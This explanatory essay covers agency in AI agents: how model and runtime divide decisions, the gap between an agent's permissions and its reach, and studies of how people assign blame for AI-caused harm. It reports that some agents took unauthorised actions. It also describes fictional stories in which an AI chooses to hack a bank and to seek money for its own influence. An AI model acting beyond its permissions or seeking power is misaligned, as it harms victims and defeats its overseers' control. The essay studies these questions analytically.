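*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the model and the runtime work together. The runtime gives the model the user's goal, a list of available tools and the results so far. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as a web search. The runtime carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. These steps repeat until a stopping condition is met. The runtime also stores memories, checks permissions and decides whether to retry a failed action. The model can access this information only if the runtime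 includes it in the input.

The paper calls the boundary between a control system's learned model and its engineered software the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body. It makes no claim about whether such systems have minds. The software handles many functions that a person's brain would perform, including memory.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a £900 bill. The model compares the available accounts and requests one payment. The bank makes the payment, but its confirmation gets lost, so the runtime follows a fixed rule and sends the request again, and the user pays twice. The model chose the first payment for its expected effect, but the runtime repeated it without predicting anything, so the model and runtime together paid the bill twice although neither chose to.

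The runtime alone is a poor candidate for an agent, because it applies fixed rules as a thermostat does. The model is a better candidate, because it may predict what each action would do and may choose a different one when the user describes a change in consequences. But without the runtime, the model only produces text. The model and runtime together select actions for their effects and carry them out, so they are the best candidate if an agent has to act.

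Calling the model the agent and the runtime its body, as with the planner and the taxi, fits cases where the runtime simply carries out whatever the model requests. It fits less well when the runtime affects the choices themselves. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable, depending on the wording of its instructions, the format of its memory, and its rules for retrying and stopping. A small repair to the runtime can also reveal abilities that the model had seemed to lack. Testing the model in one runtime may therefore reveal little about what it would do in another.

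Designers can also change which layer makes the decisions. They can restrict a model to giving forecasts and advice and leave every action to people, or they can build more integrated agents, which learn for themselves when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. According to the paper, these agents are likely to cope better with disturbances, but they would be harder to inspect and constrain, because fewer important decisions would pass through software that people can read.

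Some of this integration happens without a new design. When developers train a model with rewards for completing tasks with tools, it can learn to make decisions that the runtime used to make. But the model may still adapt poorly, because rewards can't strengthen an action that it never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that reward training made models switch actions more often where switching helped and less often where it didn't. When the researchers had made switching rare in the models' earlier training data, however, reward training made it rarer still.

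### What an agent may do and what it can do

An agent's rules determine what it may do, but its reach is everything it is able to do. Suppose a runtime gives a model a tool that runs any program, and the model's instructions forbid opening the payroll files. If the tool can open those files, they are still within the model's reach. Removing them from that computer would reduce its reach.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do. A description of an agent's permissions can therefore make it look more closely supervised than it is.

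An agent's reach can also include what people do on its behalf. Chai and Railton describe software in smart glasses that guides the wearer through a task and adjusts to what she does. The software has no arms, but it can affect anything she can touch if she follows its instructions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* raises the same concern about systems that only give advice, since they can still influence people's beliefs and the options they consider.

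### How people assign causation

People may not use any of these criteria when they decide who caused a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a fictional story in which an AI system and a user contributed to the theft of millions of dollars from bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user had each caused the loss.

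In one study, between 52 and 56 people read each of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and it decided to hack the bank. In the last, he merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. The AI then decided to seek money to increase its own influence. The average causal ratings were:

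| What the AI chose | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The hacking, but not the goal | 51 | 80 |
| The goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants rated the AI as more of a cause when it chose the means, but the rating did not rise further when it also chose the goal. Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. These results fit the view that an agent has to choose its actions but need not choose its goals. However, with groups of this size, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points between choosing only the means and choosing the goal as well.

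The change between the first two versions is also hard to interpret, because the AI gained autonomy and the user went from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. The user's lower rating may reflect his innocence as much as the AI's autonomy.

Another study reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human hacked the bank. When the AI specified the crime, participants gave the human 84 and the AI 56. Participants therefore rated the human higher whether he ordered the crime or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following instructions as less autonomous than a person following them. When the AI asked only for money and the human thought of hacking, the ratings were 93 for the human and 27 for the AI.

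Adding a developer who had failed to test the system properly lowered the user's rating. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, participants gave the developer 82, the AI 73 and the user 38. The user's rating was down from 51 earlier, even though this story added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping.

The final study divided the AI roughly at the Cartesian cut, with a language model that interpreted the request and planned the theft, and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. They may have rated the tool higher than the language model because it was closer to the harm. A criterion based on choosing actions for their effects would instead favour the language model. When the story presented the AI as a single system, the user received 51 for the same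 request.
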